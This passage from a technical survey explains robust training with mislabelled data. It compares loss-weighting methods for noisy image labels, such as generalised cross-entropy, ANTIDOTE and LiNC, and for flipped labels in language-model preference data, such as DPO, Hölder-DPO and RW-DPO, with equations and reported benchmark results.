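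One beetle known to be *concinna* would usually be enough to identify the *concinna* solution, because its angle will be closer to the correct mean about 99% of the time. But the solution chosen from a list can be no more accurate than the best candidate on it. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) therefore seeks more accurate lists, noting that earlier algorithms produced only low-accuracy ones.

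Verified examples can also provide the starting fit. When developers train language models on preference data, an already trained model fills that role. However they are used, the verified examples have to cover the cases the attacker chose. If someone verifies 20 of the 1,000 reviews at random, there is about a 29% chance of missing all 60 that concern the targeted brand. Verifying a few reviews of each brand would be much more useful.

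## Weighting by loss in neural networks with mislabelled data

Verified labels are expensive, so most methods for mislabelled images set the weights from the training data alone. An image classifier gives each possible label a probability. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the recorded label. This loss is the label's negative log-likelihood, so ordinary training is maximum likelihood, as *rSDNet* (2026) points out. Weighting an example's gradient is therefore the same as weighting its score.

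### A power of the predicted probability

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, replaced −log p with

(1 − p^q) / q

where q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0 this becomes −log p, and at q = 1 it is 1 − p, which is half the absolute error. Its gradient with respect to the network's parameters is

−p^(q−1) ∇p = p^q × (−∇p / p)

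The expression in brackets is the gradient of −log p, so the new loss multiplies the ordinary gradient by p^q.

At q = 0.7, the value Zhang and Sabuncu used in most of their experiments, the weight is 0.93 for p = 0.9, 0.62 for p = 0.5 and 0.04 for p = 0.01. A network that recognises dogs gives "cat" a low probability on a photograph of a dog, so a wrong "cat" label there has little effect. But a correct label on a blurred photograph may have p = 0.5 and lose more than a third of its weight.

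The factor p^q is the density power weight with q in place of b, and it discounts uncertain examples whether or not the labels fit the model. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 on 1,000 blurred photographs, and 500 of them have that label. The labels match the predicted frequency exactly, so weighted likelihood would leave every weight at 1, while generalised cross-entropy gives all 1,000 a weight of 0.62. Weighted likelihood would require grouping similar images to compare labels with predictions in this way, because each image usually occurs only once.

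Generalised cross-entropy also lacks the term that density power divergence subtracts to prevent bias. If 70% of labellers would call an image a cat and 30% a fox, cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.70. With q = 0.7, the generalised loss is lowest at 0.94, because minimising it raises the odds to the power 1/(1 − q). The most likely label stays the same, so accuracy need not fall, but the network becomes overconfident. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) uses the full density power divergence for networks that predict numbers instead of classes.

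### Too many outliers at the start

Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, compare losses by the size of each example's gradient with respect to its margin, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label. This size is 1 − p for cross-entropy and p^q(1 − p) for generalised cross-entropy.

| p | Cross-entropy | Generalised, q = 0.7 | Absolute error, q = 1 |
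| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy gives the most influence to the examples that fit worst. The other two losses are redescending, meaning that an example's influence is greatest when p is around 0.4 or 0.5 and falls towards zero as the fit gets worse.

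This causes trouble at the start of training because an untrained network with 100 classes gives each label a probability of about 0.01, so every example looks like an outlier. Weighted likelihood had the same problem when it started from the mean of the ten readings and gave all of them almost no weight.

Ou and Zhang compared the losses on correctly labelled data. On CIFAR-10, absolute error reached 91.9% accuracy and cross-entropy 93.0%. On CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, absolute error reached only 9.9%, compared with 71.0% for cross-entropy. Generalised cross-entropy came within about a percentage point of cross-entropy on both (92.8% and 70.1%). Zhang and Sabuncu trained with absolute error for much longer on CIFAR-100, but after 2,000 epochs (passes through the data) its best accuracy was still 38.3%, which cross-entropy passed in seven epochs.

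Ou and Zhang fixed this by rescaling the margin by its expected starting value, so that the initial weights no longer depend on the number of classes. In these runs, accuracy with absolute error on correctly labelled CIFAR-100 images rose from 3.7% to 71.0%. The low accuracy on clean data had come almost entirely from the initial weights.

### Early learning and late memorisation

When Zhang and Sabuncu gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 images random wrong labels, a network trained with cross-entropy at first assigned those labels low probabilities. The probabilities rose quickly later, as the network began to memorise individual images. Devansh Arpit and colleagues had described this delayed memorisation in 2017. Ou and Zhang attribute it to the way gradients from correctly labelled images of dogs, for example, push the network in similar directions, while gradients from random errors push it in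 many different ones.

The table of pushes shows why the network memorises wrong labels. If 60 correct labels have p = 0.99 and 40 wrong ones have p = 0.01, cross-entropy gives the correct labels a combined push of 0.6 and the wrong ones 39.6. With q = 0.7, the wrong labels' total falls to 1.6, still more than the correct labels' total. With absolute error it falls to 0.4, which is less. The correct labels lose even that advantage if training continues until they fit almost perfectly, because their push then goes to zero.

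Ou and Zhang found that the training schedule can also change how robust a loss is. On MNIST, networks trained with absolute error eventually fitted the wrong labels when training continued at a constant learning rate, even though in theory random label errors don't change the loss's minimum. But cross-entropy became robust when they raised or lowered the learning rate. A loss that looks robust at one stopping time may therefore not be robust at another.

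Zhang and Sabuncu's remedy was a truncated loss, which is constant when p is below a threshold k, so those examples contribute no gradient. Minimising this loss is equivalent to choosing which examples to keep, with a fixed penalty of (1 − k^q)/q for each one dropped, which is 0.55 when q = 0.7 and k = 0.5. This is hard removal, but the number removed depends on how many examples fit badly. With an untrained network, almost every example would be removed, so Zhang and Sabuncu first trained on all the CIFAR-10 images for 40 epochs and then updated the kept set every ten epochs.

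In a test with 40% wrong labels, a small network's accuracy after 100 epochs was 62.4% with cross-entropy, 64.8% with generalised cross-entropy and 79.1% with the truncated version. The network had started to memorise labels long before then, and the smooth weights of generalised cross-entropy had done little more than delay this.

### Losses, mixtures and verified labels

Methods that choose examples by their loss also rely on early learning. In Bo Han and colleagues' Co-teaching, from 2018, two networks train side by side, and each learns from the examples on which the other has the smallest losses. If the user sets the share of examples to keep, this is fixed trimming in which a second network ranks the examples.

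A mixture model can estimate the share instead. DivideMix, published by Junnan Li and colleagues in 2020, fits two normal distributions to the losses and treats the one with the lower mean as the correctly labelled group. An example's weight is the probability that its loss belongs to that group. Suppose 80% of the losses centre on 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the other 20% centre on 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6. A loss of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.80, and a loss of 1.0 gets a weight of 0.10. DivideMix also keeps the suspect images in training but discards their labels.

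The mixture removes the need for a noise rate, but it assumes that two groups exist. On clean data, it may split easy images from hard ones.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs*, fit a mixture to a different quantity, which is how much each part of an input contributes to the network's prediction. They reason that a network must rely on irrelevant features to fit a corrupted example. They then remove the neurons most sensitive to the suspect group and continue training on the rest of the data. On CIFAR-10 with added label noise, accuracy was about ten percentage points higher than with standard retraining.

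Mengye Ren and colleagues (2018) learned the weights from a small set of verified examples. Let gᵢ be the gradient of training example i's loss and v the average gradient over the verified set. A training step of size η with weights wᵢ changes the verified loss by approximately

−η (w₁ g₁·v + w₂ g₂·v + … + wₙ gₙ·v)

so an example helps if its gradient points in a similar direction to v. The method gives more weight to such examples and none to those that point the opposite way. It requires no noise rate, and a wrong label need not have a high loss to lose its weight. But correct labels can lose weight too, if the verified set is small or doesn't cover their part of the data.

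### ANTIDOTE

Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels*, introduced ANTIDOTE, which chooses the weights and the network together. It minimises the weighted average loss while limiting how uneven the weights can be. In the version they used for most experiments, the weights average 1 and must satisfy

(w₁ log w₁ + w₂ log w₂ + … + wₙ log wₙ) / n ≤ δ

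The left side is a Kullback–Leibler divergence and is zero when all the weights are equal. A larger δ allows more discounting. To drop a share r of the examples and weight the rest equally, δ must be log(1/(1 − r)), which is 0.22 for r = 20%.

For each batch of images, the algorithm computes the losses Lᵢ, finds the number λ that satisfies the limit, and takes a training step with weights

wᵢ = exp(−Lᵢ/(λ + κ)) / (batch average of the same quantity)

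The small constant κ adds a penalty for uneven weights. Finding λ is a one-dimensional problem and adds little time. Training for 120 epochs on CIFAR-10 took 3 minutes 52 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 36 seconds for cross-entropy.

Since Lᵢ = −log pᵢ, the numerator is pᵢ raised to the power 1/(λ + κ). ANTIDOTE therefore uses the same kind of weight as generalised cross-entropy, but it changes the power from batch to batch and divides by the average weight. The budget δ determines the power, so an example's weight depends on how it compares with the rest of its batch.

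In a batch of ten with δ = 0.1, where eight labels have p = 0.9 and two wrong ones have p = 0.01, the power is 0.36 and each wrong label gets a weight of 0.23. If all ten labels are correct but two have p = 0.6 because the images are hard, the power rises to about 4 and those two also get a weight of 0.23. Because ANTIDOTE discounts the hard labels as much as the wrong ones, it belongs with the budgeted methods, even though its weights are smooth.

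Birrell and Ebrahimi prove that minimising the objective recovers the true labels if errors are equally common for every image, the correct label is more common than any single wrong one, and δ matches the error rate. The theorem assumes unlimited data. On a finite training set, a network that memorised every label would also reach zero loss.

The table gives CIFAR-10 test accuracy, in percent, after the last epoch. Birrell and Ebrahimi ran ANTIDOTE themselves and took the figures for the other losses from an earlier paper whose settings they followed.

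| Loss | Clean | 20% random | 40% random | 60% random | 40% class-dependent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 90.5 | 75.5 | 58.5 | 39.2 | 75.3 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 89.4 | 86.9 | 82.2 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Best of 13 other losses | 91.4 | 89.3 | 86.2 | 80.4 | 79.4 |
| ANTIDOTE | 91.9 | 90.3 | 87.7 | 83.2 | 84.6 |

Generalised cross-entropy loses about one point on clean data and gains 11 points when 20% of the labels are wrong. ANTIDOTE appears to lose nothing on clean data, but this result assumes the user knows the labels are clean, because Birrell and Ebrahimi set δ separately for each column, from 0.02 on clean data to 0.27, 0.57 and 1 at the three random noise rates. They don't report how many points ANTIDOTE loses on clean data with a δ of 0.27, which matters more in practice.

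Generalised cross-entropy does worse than cross-entropy in the last column, where the errors follow a pattern, such as trucks labelled as cars. A network that learns the pattern gives a truck a probability of 0.6 for "truck" and 0.4 for "car". With q = 0.7, correct labels then get a weight of 0.70 and wrong ones 0.53. If the 40% of labels that are wrong were instead spread evenly over the nine other classes, each wrong label would have a probability of only 0.04 and a weight of 0.11.

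Zhang and Sabuncu also found that generalised cross-entropy did worse than cross-entropy with 40% class-dependent errors. Its accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 80.1% for cross-entropy and 82.3% for the truncated loss. The truncated loss may have done better because its cut-off of 0.5 falls between 0.4 and 0.6, the proportions of wrong and correct labels in the affected classes.

### LiNC

Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg (2026), in *LiNC*, give every training example its own trust value α, which starts at 1. Instead of the recorded label alone, the network learns from the mixture

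α × (recorded label) + (1 − α) × (the network's current prediction)

With this target, the gradient is exactly α times the ordinary gradient, so α is a weight on the score. The algorithm learns α by gradient descent too. The derivative of the loss with respect to α is

−log p − H

where H is the entropy of the prediction, which is the average loss the network would expect if its own probabilities were right. Trust falls if the actual loss exceeds the expected one.

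LiNC's comparison of loss with entropy is closer to weighted likelihood than weighting by a power of p is. If a network gives two labels a probability of 0.5 each, the loss and the entropy are both 0.69, so the gradient doesn't change α. If it gives the recorded label 0.1 and another label 0.9, the loss is 2.30 and the entropy 0.33, so trust in the recorded label falls. However, even when the network's probabilities are right, one in ten such images should have the less likely label, and LiNC lowers trust in those labels too. This happens because LiNC compares one label at a time with the prediction, whereas weighted likelihood compares frequencies.

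After five epochs, LiNC fits a mixture of three normal distributions to the trust values and treats the three groups as images with wrong, ambiguous and correct labels. For the next five epochs, the network trains on its own predicted probabilities for images in the group with the lowest trust values. LiNC then replaces those images' labels with the classes the network predicts as most likely and trains normally for 60 more epochs. Moturu and colleagues added the middle group because LiNC changed many correct labels when the mixture had only two groups. The user doesn't have to supply a noise rate or verified labels.

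They tested LiNC on ten sets of medical images with random label errors. They used a network already trained on other images and updated only its last layers. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged across the ten sets. "Best" is the highest accuracy at any epoch.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary, best | LiNC, best | Ordinary, last epoch | LiNC, last epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 88.4 | 89.0 | 84.9 | 87.1 |
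| 30% | 85.6 | 87.4 | 72.4 | 84.7 |
| 50% | 81.9 | 83.8 | 58.8 | 80.2 |

LiNC's advantage is large at the last epoch but averages only 1.3 points at the best epoch, so someone with a reliable way to choose when to stop would get most of the benefit from ordinary training. LiNC looks stronger as a way to find wrong labels. On one data set with 20% wrong labels, a wrongly labelled image had lower trust than a correctly labelled one 98% of the time, compared with 91% for the best competing score.

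With no wrong labels, ordinary training averaged 89.1% accuracy. Moturu and colleagues don't give this figure for LiNC, but they warn that the mixture will have three groups even when fitted to clean data. With 10% of labels wrong, LiNC lowered last-epoch accuracy on one set of tissue images from 95.4% to 91.5%. This was the only one of 50 last-epoch comparisons in which LiNC did worse than ordinary training, but it was at the lowest rate of wrong labels tested.

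### Errors made by people

Human errors are harder to discount than random ones, because people tend to confuse images that look alike. Ou and Zhang trained on CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators and compared the average weights of correctly and wrongly labelled images, counting 1 − p as part of the weight.

| Loss | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, human errors | Weight of correct labels relative to wrong ones |
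| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 90.6 | 62.1 | 0.53 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 90.4 | 68.5 | 0.72 |
| Absolute error | 89.3 | 78.9 | 1.32 |

Training with absolute error lowered the score by 1.3 points on clean data and raised it by almost 17 on data with human labelling errors. Generalised cross-entropy lowered it very little on clean data but raised it much less on the mislabelled data, and it still gave wrong labels more weight than correct ones.

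On CIFAR-100 the gains are smaller. When 40% of the labels had random errors, Zhang and Sabuncu's loss raised accuracy from 48.2% to 61.8%. On CIFAR-100N, which has a similar rate of human errors, Birrell and Ebrahimi report 55.5% for cross-entropy, 56.7% for generalised cross-entropy and 62.2% for ANTIDOTE. Ordinary training on the correct labels gives about 71%.

Methods that make further use of the images are more accurate than weighting alone. DivideMix reached 71.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100N, and ANTIDOTE reached 72.3% when Birrell and Ebrahimi combined it with techniques such as training two networks and learning from images without their labels. The choice of weights made little difference once such techniques were added, and the best competing loss reached 72.0% with similar additions.

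Weighting can also hurt performance on real data. On WebVision, a set of web images with unreliable labels, generalised cross-entropy reached 62.0%, compared with 66.1% for cross-entropy and 72.1% for ANTIDOTE. WebVision has no corrected version of its training labels, so we can't tell how much of the four-point drop would also occur on clean data.

### When the noise rate is wrong

None of these experiments compares smooth weights with fixed trimming on the same network, whether the trimmed fraction matches the true noise rate or not. Shen and Sanghavi's trimming results come from different networks and training schedules, so their accuracies are not comparable with these.

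The closest test is Birrell and Ebrahimi's search over δ. With 20% random errors on CIFAR-10, they tried nine values around the one their formula recommends. Accuracy ranged from 85.1% to 90.3%, with 89.3% at the formula's value of 0.22. Cross-entropy reached 75.5%, so a moderately wrong budget was much better than none. The best result is also the one in their main table, which suggests they may have tuned δ on the test images.

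Birrell and Ebrahimi also offer a version that adjusts the budget during training, with a penalty that grows with the share of examples it could drop. It reached 92.1% on clean data and 90.5% with 20% random errors, about the same as the hand-tuned version. The strength of the penalty must still be chosen, and they used values from 0.05 to 5 for different kinds and rates of noise, but they say the results are much less sensitive to it than to δ.

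Most of these tests use far more label errors than a typical curated data set contains. Jin and colleagues cite an estimate that about 4% of the labels in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, are wrong or ambiguous. The closest test is the 10% class-dependent setting on CIFAR-10, where about 5% of all labels are wrong because only half the classes are affected. In that setting, Birrell and Ebrahimi report last-epoch accuracies of 87.0% for cross-entropy, 88.4% for generalised cross-entropy and 91.4% for ANTIDOTE. Zhang and Sabuncu chose the stopping time with a validation set and found almost no difference, with accuracies of 90.7% for cross-entropy and 90.9% for their own loss.

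## Flipped labels in language-model preference data

Wrong labels appear to be much more common in language-model preference data than in curated image collections. To build this data, developers show an annotator a prompt and two responses and record which response the annotator prefers. A wrong label is flipped, meaning that it marks the worse response as the better one. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites reports that over 25% of the feedback in Anthropic HH, a widely used preference data set, is inconsistent.

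Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of label noise in *PORT*. In the first, every label has the same probability of being flipped. In the second, that probability depends on how close the two responses are in quality, and it approaches one half when annotators can hardly tell them apart. The second kind is much harder to detect, because a label that contradicts a good model may be an annotator's honest opinion rather than a careless mistake.

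### DPO and its margin

Most of the work on this problem concerns Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a training method that Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a numerical quality and the probability that an annotator prefers the first of two responses is σ(difference in quality), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). DPO takes the difference in quality from the language model itself. For a prompt x, a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, the margin is

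d = β [log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x))]

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference model, and β is a constant. The margin is positive if training has raised the preferred response's probability by a larger factor than the rejected response's.

DPO is maximum likelihood, because its loss, −log σ(d), is the negative log-likelihood of the label, where d is the pair's margin. Each pair pushes its own margin upwards with strength 1 − σ(d), which is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at −2. The labels that fit worst therefore have the most influence, as they do under cross-entropy.

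### What one label can reveal

Suppose we know that the true margin between two responses is 2. An honest annotator prefers the better response 88% of the time, so a flipped label favours it only 12% of the time. If half of all labels are flipped, the best rule for detecting a flip from one label is to call it flipped when it favours the worse response. This rule errs 12% of the time.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the lowest possible error in this situation is

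1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

which is 27% at a true margin of 1 and 1.8% at a margin of 4. No algorithm can do better, because the calculation already assumes that the true margin is known. To find every flip among n pairs, the margins must be of order log n, or about 10 for 20,000 pairs.

Real data usually contain fewer flipped labels than correct ones, so a contradiction is weaker evidence of a flip. If 10% of the labels are flipped, a label that contradicts a true margin of 2 is still unflipped 55% of the time. A flip is the more likely explanation only when the margin exceeds log 9, or about 2.2. Repeated labels for the same pair could provide more evidence, but most of the methods below have only one label per pair.

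### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa and colleagues multiply each pair's push by σ(d)^γ, usually with γ = 2. This is the density power weight with γ in place of b. At that value of γ, it cuts the push from 0.88 to 0.01 when the margin is −2. When the margin is zero, and the model favours neither response, it still removes three-quarters of the push.

They prove that the resulting method, Hölder-DPO, is redescending. The influence function of a flipped pair is proportional to the pair's gradient at the fit to clean data. For DPO, this gradient has size

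σ(−d) × |∇log π(y₁|x) − ∇log π(y₂|x)|

up to a constant. As the flipped label contradicts the model more and more strongly, d goes to minus infinity and σ(−d) goes to 1, so DPO's influence does not fade. Hölder-DPO multiplies the gradient by σ(d)^γ. If the gradients of log π never exceed some size C, the influence is at most a constant times 2C·σ(d)^γ, which goes to zero. The same analysis shows that DPO and four of its variants, some of them designed to be robust, are not redescending.

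The proof does not require a linear model, so in principle it can apply to a language model. But it describes the first-order effect of flips at the exact minimum of the loss, which a few epochs of training may not reach. It also concerns only labels that strongly contradict the model. When the model scores two responses almost equally, σ(d) is near 0.5, and a flipped label keeps about a quarter of its push, the same as a correct label would.

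(The loss that Fujisawa and colleagues minimise in practice estimates a correction term from the observed pairs, which multiplies the push by another factor of 1 − σ(d). The method is still redescending.)

### Estimating how many labels are wrong

Hölder-DPO also estimates the contamination rate. If the flipped pairs have almost no effect on the fit, the loss in effect compares the model with (1 − ε) times the distribution of correct labels. Fujisawa and colleagues therefore multiply the model by an adjustable scale, find the best scale for the fitted model, and take it as an estimate of 1 − ε. Writing p for the probability σ(d) that the model gives to each label, their formula reduces to

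1 − ε̂ = mean(p^γ) × mean(p) / mean(p^(1+γ))

The formula is exactly right if every correct label has p = 1 and every flipped one has p = 0. But suppose no labels are flipped, half the pairs are easy with p = 0.9, and the other half are close calls with p = 0.5. With γ = 2, the formula gives a contamination rate of 13%. It returns zero only when all the probabilities are equal, so it counts some genuine ambiguity as contamination.

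In the best-known result, Fujisawa and colleagues use Phi-2, a small language model, to estimate that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic HH are wrong. The figure agrees with the earlier reports, but part of it may come from pairs where neither label is clearly right. When the researchers inspected the suspect pairs, they often found prompts that a model should refuse, with two responses that both supplied the information.

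The estimate also depends on γ. In a test with GPT-2 Large, a sentiment classifier ranked generated continuations of film reviews, and 40% of the labels were then flipped. Hölder-DPO flagged the worst-fitting pairs, up to the estimated number of flips. Precision is the share of flagged pairs whose labels had been flipped, and the last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| γ | Estimated share flipped | Precision | Share of flips found |
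| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 0.64 | 40% |
| 2 | 24% | 0.93 | 55% |
| 4 | 31% | 0.89 | 69% |
| 6 | 41% | 0.83 | 86% |
| 8 | 44% | 0.79 | 86% |

The default of γ = 2 gives very reliable flags but misses almost half of the flips. These estimates alone can't show whether the true flip rate is 24% or 44%, so choosing γ partly means choosing how many labels to flag.

As a training loss, Hölder-DPO gave moderate gains on larger models. With 40% of the labels flipped in a multilingual data set, GPT-4 rated the responses of a 12-billion-parameter model trained with Hölder-DPO above the reference answers 64.7% of the time. The rate was 60.2% with DPO and 62.0% with Dr. DPO, an earlier robust variant.

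Hölder-DPO may be more useful as a filter. Fujisawa and colleagues used it to remove suspect pairs from Anthropic HH, then trained a model on the rest with ordinary DPO. That model had a higher win rate than one trained with Hölder-DPO on all the original data. They explain that simpler methods align a model more effectively once the wrong labels are gone. This is consistent with Hölder-DPO discounting every correct label the model is unsure about.

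### RW-DPO

Luo and colleagues wanted correct labels to keep their full influence. Their method, RW-DPO, gives every pair a reliability weight w between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the recorded label as

w σ(d) + (1 − w) σ(−d)

With w = 1 this is DPO. With w = 0.5 the label has probability one half whatever the model predicts, so it carries no information. With w = 0 the method treats the label as reversed.

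Without a penalty on the weights, the likelihood would be highest with w = 0 for every label that contradicts the model. RW-DPO therefore adds a penalty on −log w. The penalty is zero at w = 1 and rises steeply as w starts to fall, so a weight stays at exactly 1 unless lowering it improves the likelihood enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty levels off as w falls further, so it remains finite even for a full reversal.

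Let m = 2σ(d) − 1, which runs from −1 for complete disagreement with the label to 1 for complete agreement. For a fixed model, the weight update is

w = 1 if m ≥ 0

w = min{1, s(1 − m) / (2|m|(1 + s))} if m < 0

where s is the slope of the penalty at the current weight. It starts at e^c − 1 and shrinks as the weight falls. If s reaches zero, a label that still contradicts the model gets a weight of exactly 0. The user chooses the cut c, and on the first pass a pair loses weight only if its margin is below −c. For this step, RW-DPO measures margins in robust standard deviations, because otherwise the method would flag more and more pairs as training made all the margins larger.

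The algorithm starts from a plain DPO fit, then alternates between updating the weights and training on the weighted pairs. The starting fit matters because reversing every label and replacing every w with 1 − w gives the same likelihood. Starting from DPO keeps the algorithm near the solution in which most labels are treated as correct.

A weight of 0.6 is close to the value at which a label carries no information. The table compares the push of one pair under the three methods, using γ = 2 for Hölder-DPO and, for RW-DPO, the settings that Luo and colleagues used on a language model. Its values rest on the assumption that one robust standard deviation equals a margin of 1.

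| Margin | DPO push | Hölder-DPO push | RW-DPO weight | RW-DPO push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.0003 | 0.55 | 0.004 |

RW-DPO does not discount labels on pairs that the model scores almost equally, and it gives almost no weight to the labels that contradict the model most. In this respect it is closer to weighted likelihood than Hölder-DPO is. But like LiNC, it treats each label separately, so it also discounts genuine labels that strongly contradict the model.

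### Other ways to weight preferences

ROPO (2025) learns a weight for each preference pair under a constraint on how much data to keep. It can discard a label but not reverse it. R3M (2024) adds a separate shift to each pair's margin and penalises the size of the shifts. According to Luo and colleagues, R3M's theory requires the share of flipped labels to shrink to zero as the data grow, which is unrealistic for preference data. PLC-DPO (2026) estimates the probability that each label is correct, flipped or a forced choice between equally good responses, and mixes the corresponding losses.

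Zhu and colleagues go below the level of the pair. A rejected response may contain correct reasoning, and a preferred one may contain a mistake, so their method, PORT, weights individual tokens (words or pieces of words). In their analysis, the best weight is proportional to

exp(−λ × flip probability × gradient size)

where λ controls how strong the discounting is. Neither the flip probability nor the gradient size is available cheaply, so PORT substitutes a quantity that needs no extra gradient computation. It ranks all the token probabilities in a batch and compares the ranks of the tokens at the same position in the two responses. This is a loose approximation, because the fortieth tokens of two different answers often have nothing to do with each other. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless report better results than methods that weight whole responses on two benchmarks.

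### Trimming against weighting in simulations

Luo and colleagues compared RW-DPO with trimmed logistic regression, which drops a fixed share of the preference pairs, those with the highest loss. They simulated pairs whose true margins were a linear function of 10 or 50 features. They tuned every method on a correctly labelled validation set containing 20% of the pairs, so these results are for a setting with plenty of verified data.

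In one design, 5% or 10% of the labels were flipped, all on pairs with true margins of at least 3.5 in absolute value. The angle error, which determines how well the model ranks responses, is the angle in radians between the estimated and true coefficients. The last column gives the size of the coefficient error relative to the size of the true coefficients in a separate design without flips.

| Method | Flips found | Correct labels flagged | Precision | Angle error | Relative error, no flips |
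| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | | | | 0.150 | 0.162 |
| Trimmed logistic | 94% | 0.4% | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.722 |
| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 0.91 | 0.092 | 0.178 |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15% | 0.35 | 0.111 | 0.250 |
| Penalised shifts | 99% | 35% | 0.19 | 0.121 | 0.466 |

Trimming and RW-DPO perform almost equally well on clear-cut flips. Trimming has slightly better precision, and RW-DPO has a slightly smaller angle error. When flips occurred only at margins of 4.5 or more, both had an angle error of 0.087.

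In the last column, where no labels are flipped, RW-DPO's error is about a tenth larger than DPO's, while the trimmed fit's is more than four times as large. Luo and colleagues attribute such losses to methods that assume a positive flip rate. A trimmed fit with a budget of zero would be DPO, so the 0.722 shows how much having to discard data hurts the fit.

This harm is large because trimming by loss removes honest labels that contradict the fit, which makes the remaining labels look too consistent. At a true margin of 2, 12% of honest labels favour the worse response. If trimming removes half of these, the remaining labels imply a margin of about 2.7. The coefficients are then too large, but their direction, which determines the ranking of responses, may be much less affected. Luo and colleagues don't report the angle error without flips.

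In this design, random flips shrink the estimated coefficients without changing their direction, so DPO already ranked responses about as well as any method. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, RW-DPO reduced the relative error from 0.632 to 0.381, but the angle error only from 0.383 to 0.378.

Flips that depended on an irrelevant feature did change the direction of the coefficient vector when the features had skewed distributions. RW-DPO then had an angle error of 0.566 radians, compared with 0.576 for trimming and 0.591 for DPO. With correct labels the error would have been 0.153, so neither RW-DPO nor trimming removed much of the error that the flips added. At a flip rate of 40%, all three methods had errors of about 1 radian.

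### Fine-tuning a language model on flipped labels

Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set, after flipping up to 30% of the labels at random. A separate reward model compared its responses with those of a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels. The table gives win rates in percent after two epochs, so 50 means as good as DPO on the unflipped labels. Both rDPO and cDPO were given the true flip rate. rDPO corrects the loss for the expected effect of the flips, and cDPO softens every label by the same amount.

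| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | cDPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50.0 | | | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| 10% | 45.9 | 49.4 | 43.9 | 53.7 | 53.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 46.6 | 36.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 40.0 | 29.9 | 54.0 | 55.1 |

With 30% of the labels flipped, RW-DPO's win rate was 55.1, about 20 points above DPO's. But it flagged only 30–31% of the flipped labels at each flip rate, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. The share of flagged labels that were actually flipped rose from about a quarter at a 10% flip rate to half at 30%.

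The gain therefore probably doesn't come mainly from finding flipped labels. PLC-DPO did just as well, even though the labels it corrected were no more likely to be flipped than labels chosen at random. Both methods also beat DPO when Luo and colleagues had flipped no labels. That may be because UltraFeedback contains errors of its own, or because reducing the influence of badly fitting pairs improves the generated text whether or not their labels are wrong.

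Other measurements make this result less convincing. RW-DPO's win rate was stable across flip rates only in the second epoch. After one epoch, it was 48.8 without flips and 31.6 with 30% flips. RW-DPO models also predicted preferences on unflipped held-out pairs less accurately. After two epochs with 30% flips, they agreed with 61.2% of those labels, compared with 65.3% for DPO. The method with the highest agreement, cDPO, had the lowest win rate. Which method is more robust depends on whether the goal is text that a reward model scores higher or more accurate prediction of annotators' choices.

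Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO finds the right direction and recovers the detectable flips, but these theorems don't cover the language-model runs. They assume margins that are linear in a fixed number of features, true margins that grow faster than log n, a starting fit that points in the right direction, and a full refit after each weight update. The main versions also need a cut that shrinks towards zero. One extension allows a fixed cut, but only with settings that can fully reverse a label, and in the language-model runs no weight could fall below about 0.54. The limit on how much can be learned from one label still applies, because it takes the true margins as given and doesn't depend on how they are estimated.

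### Why the detection results differ

Fujisawa and colleagues report almost perfect detection of flipped labels on Golden HH, a cleaned version of Anthropic HH, using two small language models. RW-DPO flagged less than a third of the flipped labels with a model of the same family and size as one of these two.

The data probably explain most of the difference. In Golden HH, GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses, so a flip puts GPT-4's answer in the rejected position. A model trained on 42,500 pairs can learn to recognise GPT-4's style, which makes the true margins large, and the detection limit then allows almost every flip to be found. The film-review test also excluded the closest pairs, since Fujisawa and colleagues kept only those whose sentiment scores differed by more than 0.1.

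The two responses in each UltraFeedback pair seem to be much harder to tell apart. With 10% of the training labels flipped, the RW-DPO model agreed with only 64% of unflipped held-out labels. If it did no better on the training pairs, and we flagged every label it disagreed with, only about 17% of the flagged labels would actually be flipped. RW-DPO reaches 24% by flagging only the stronger disagreements.

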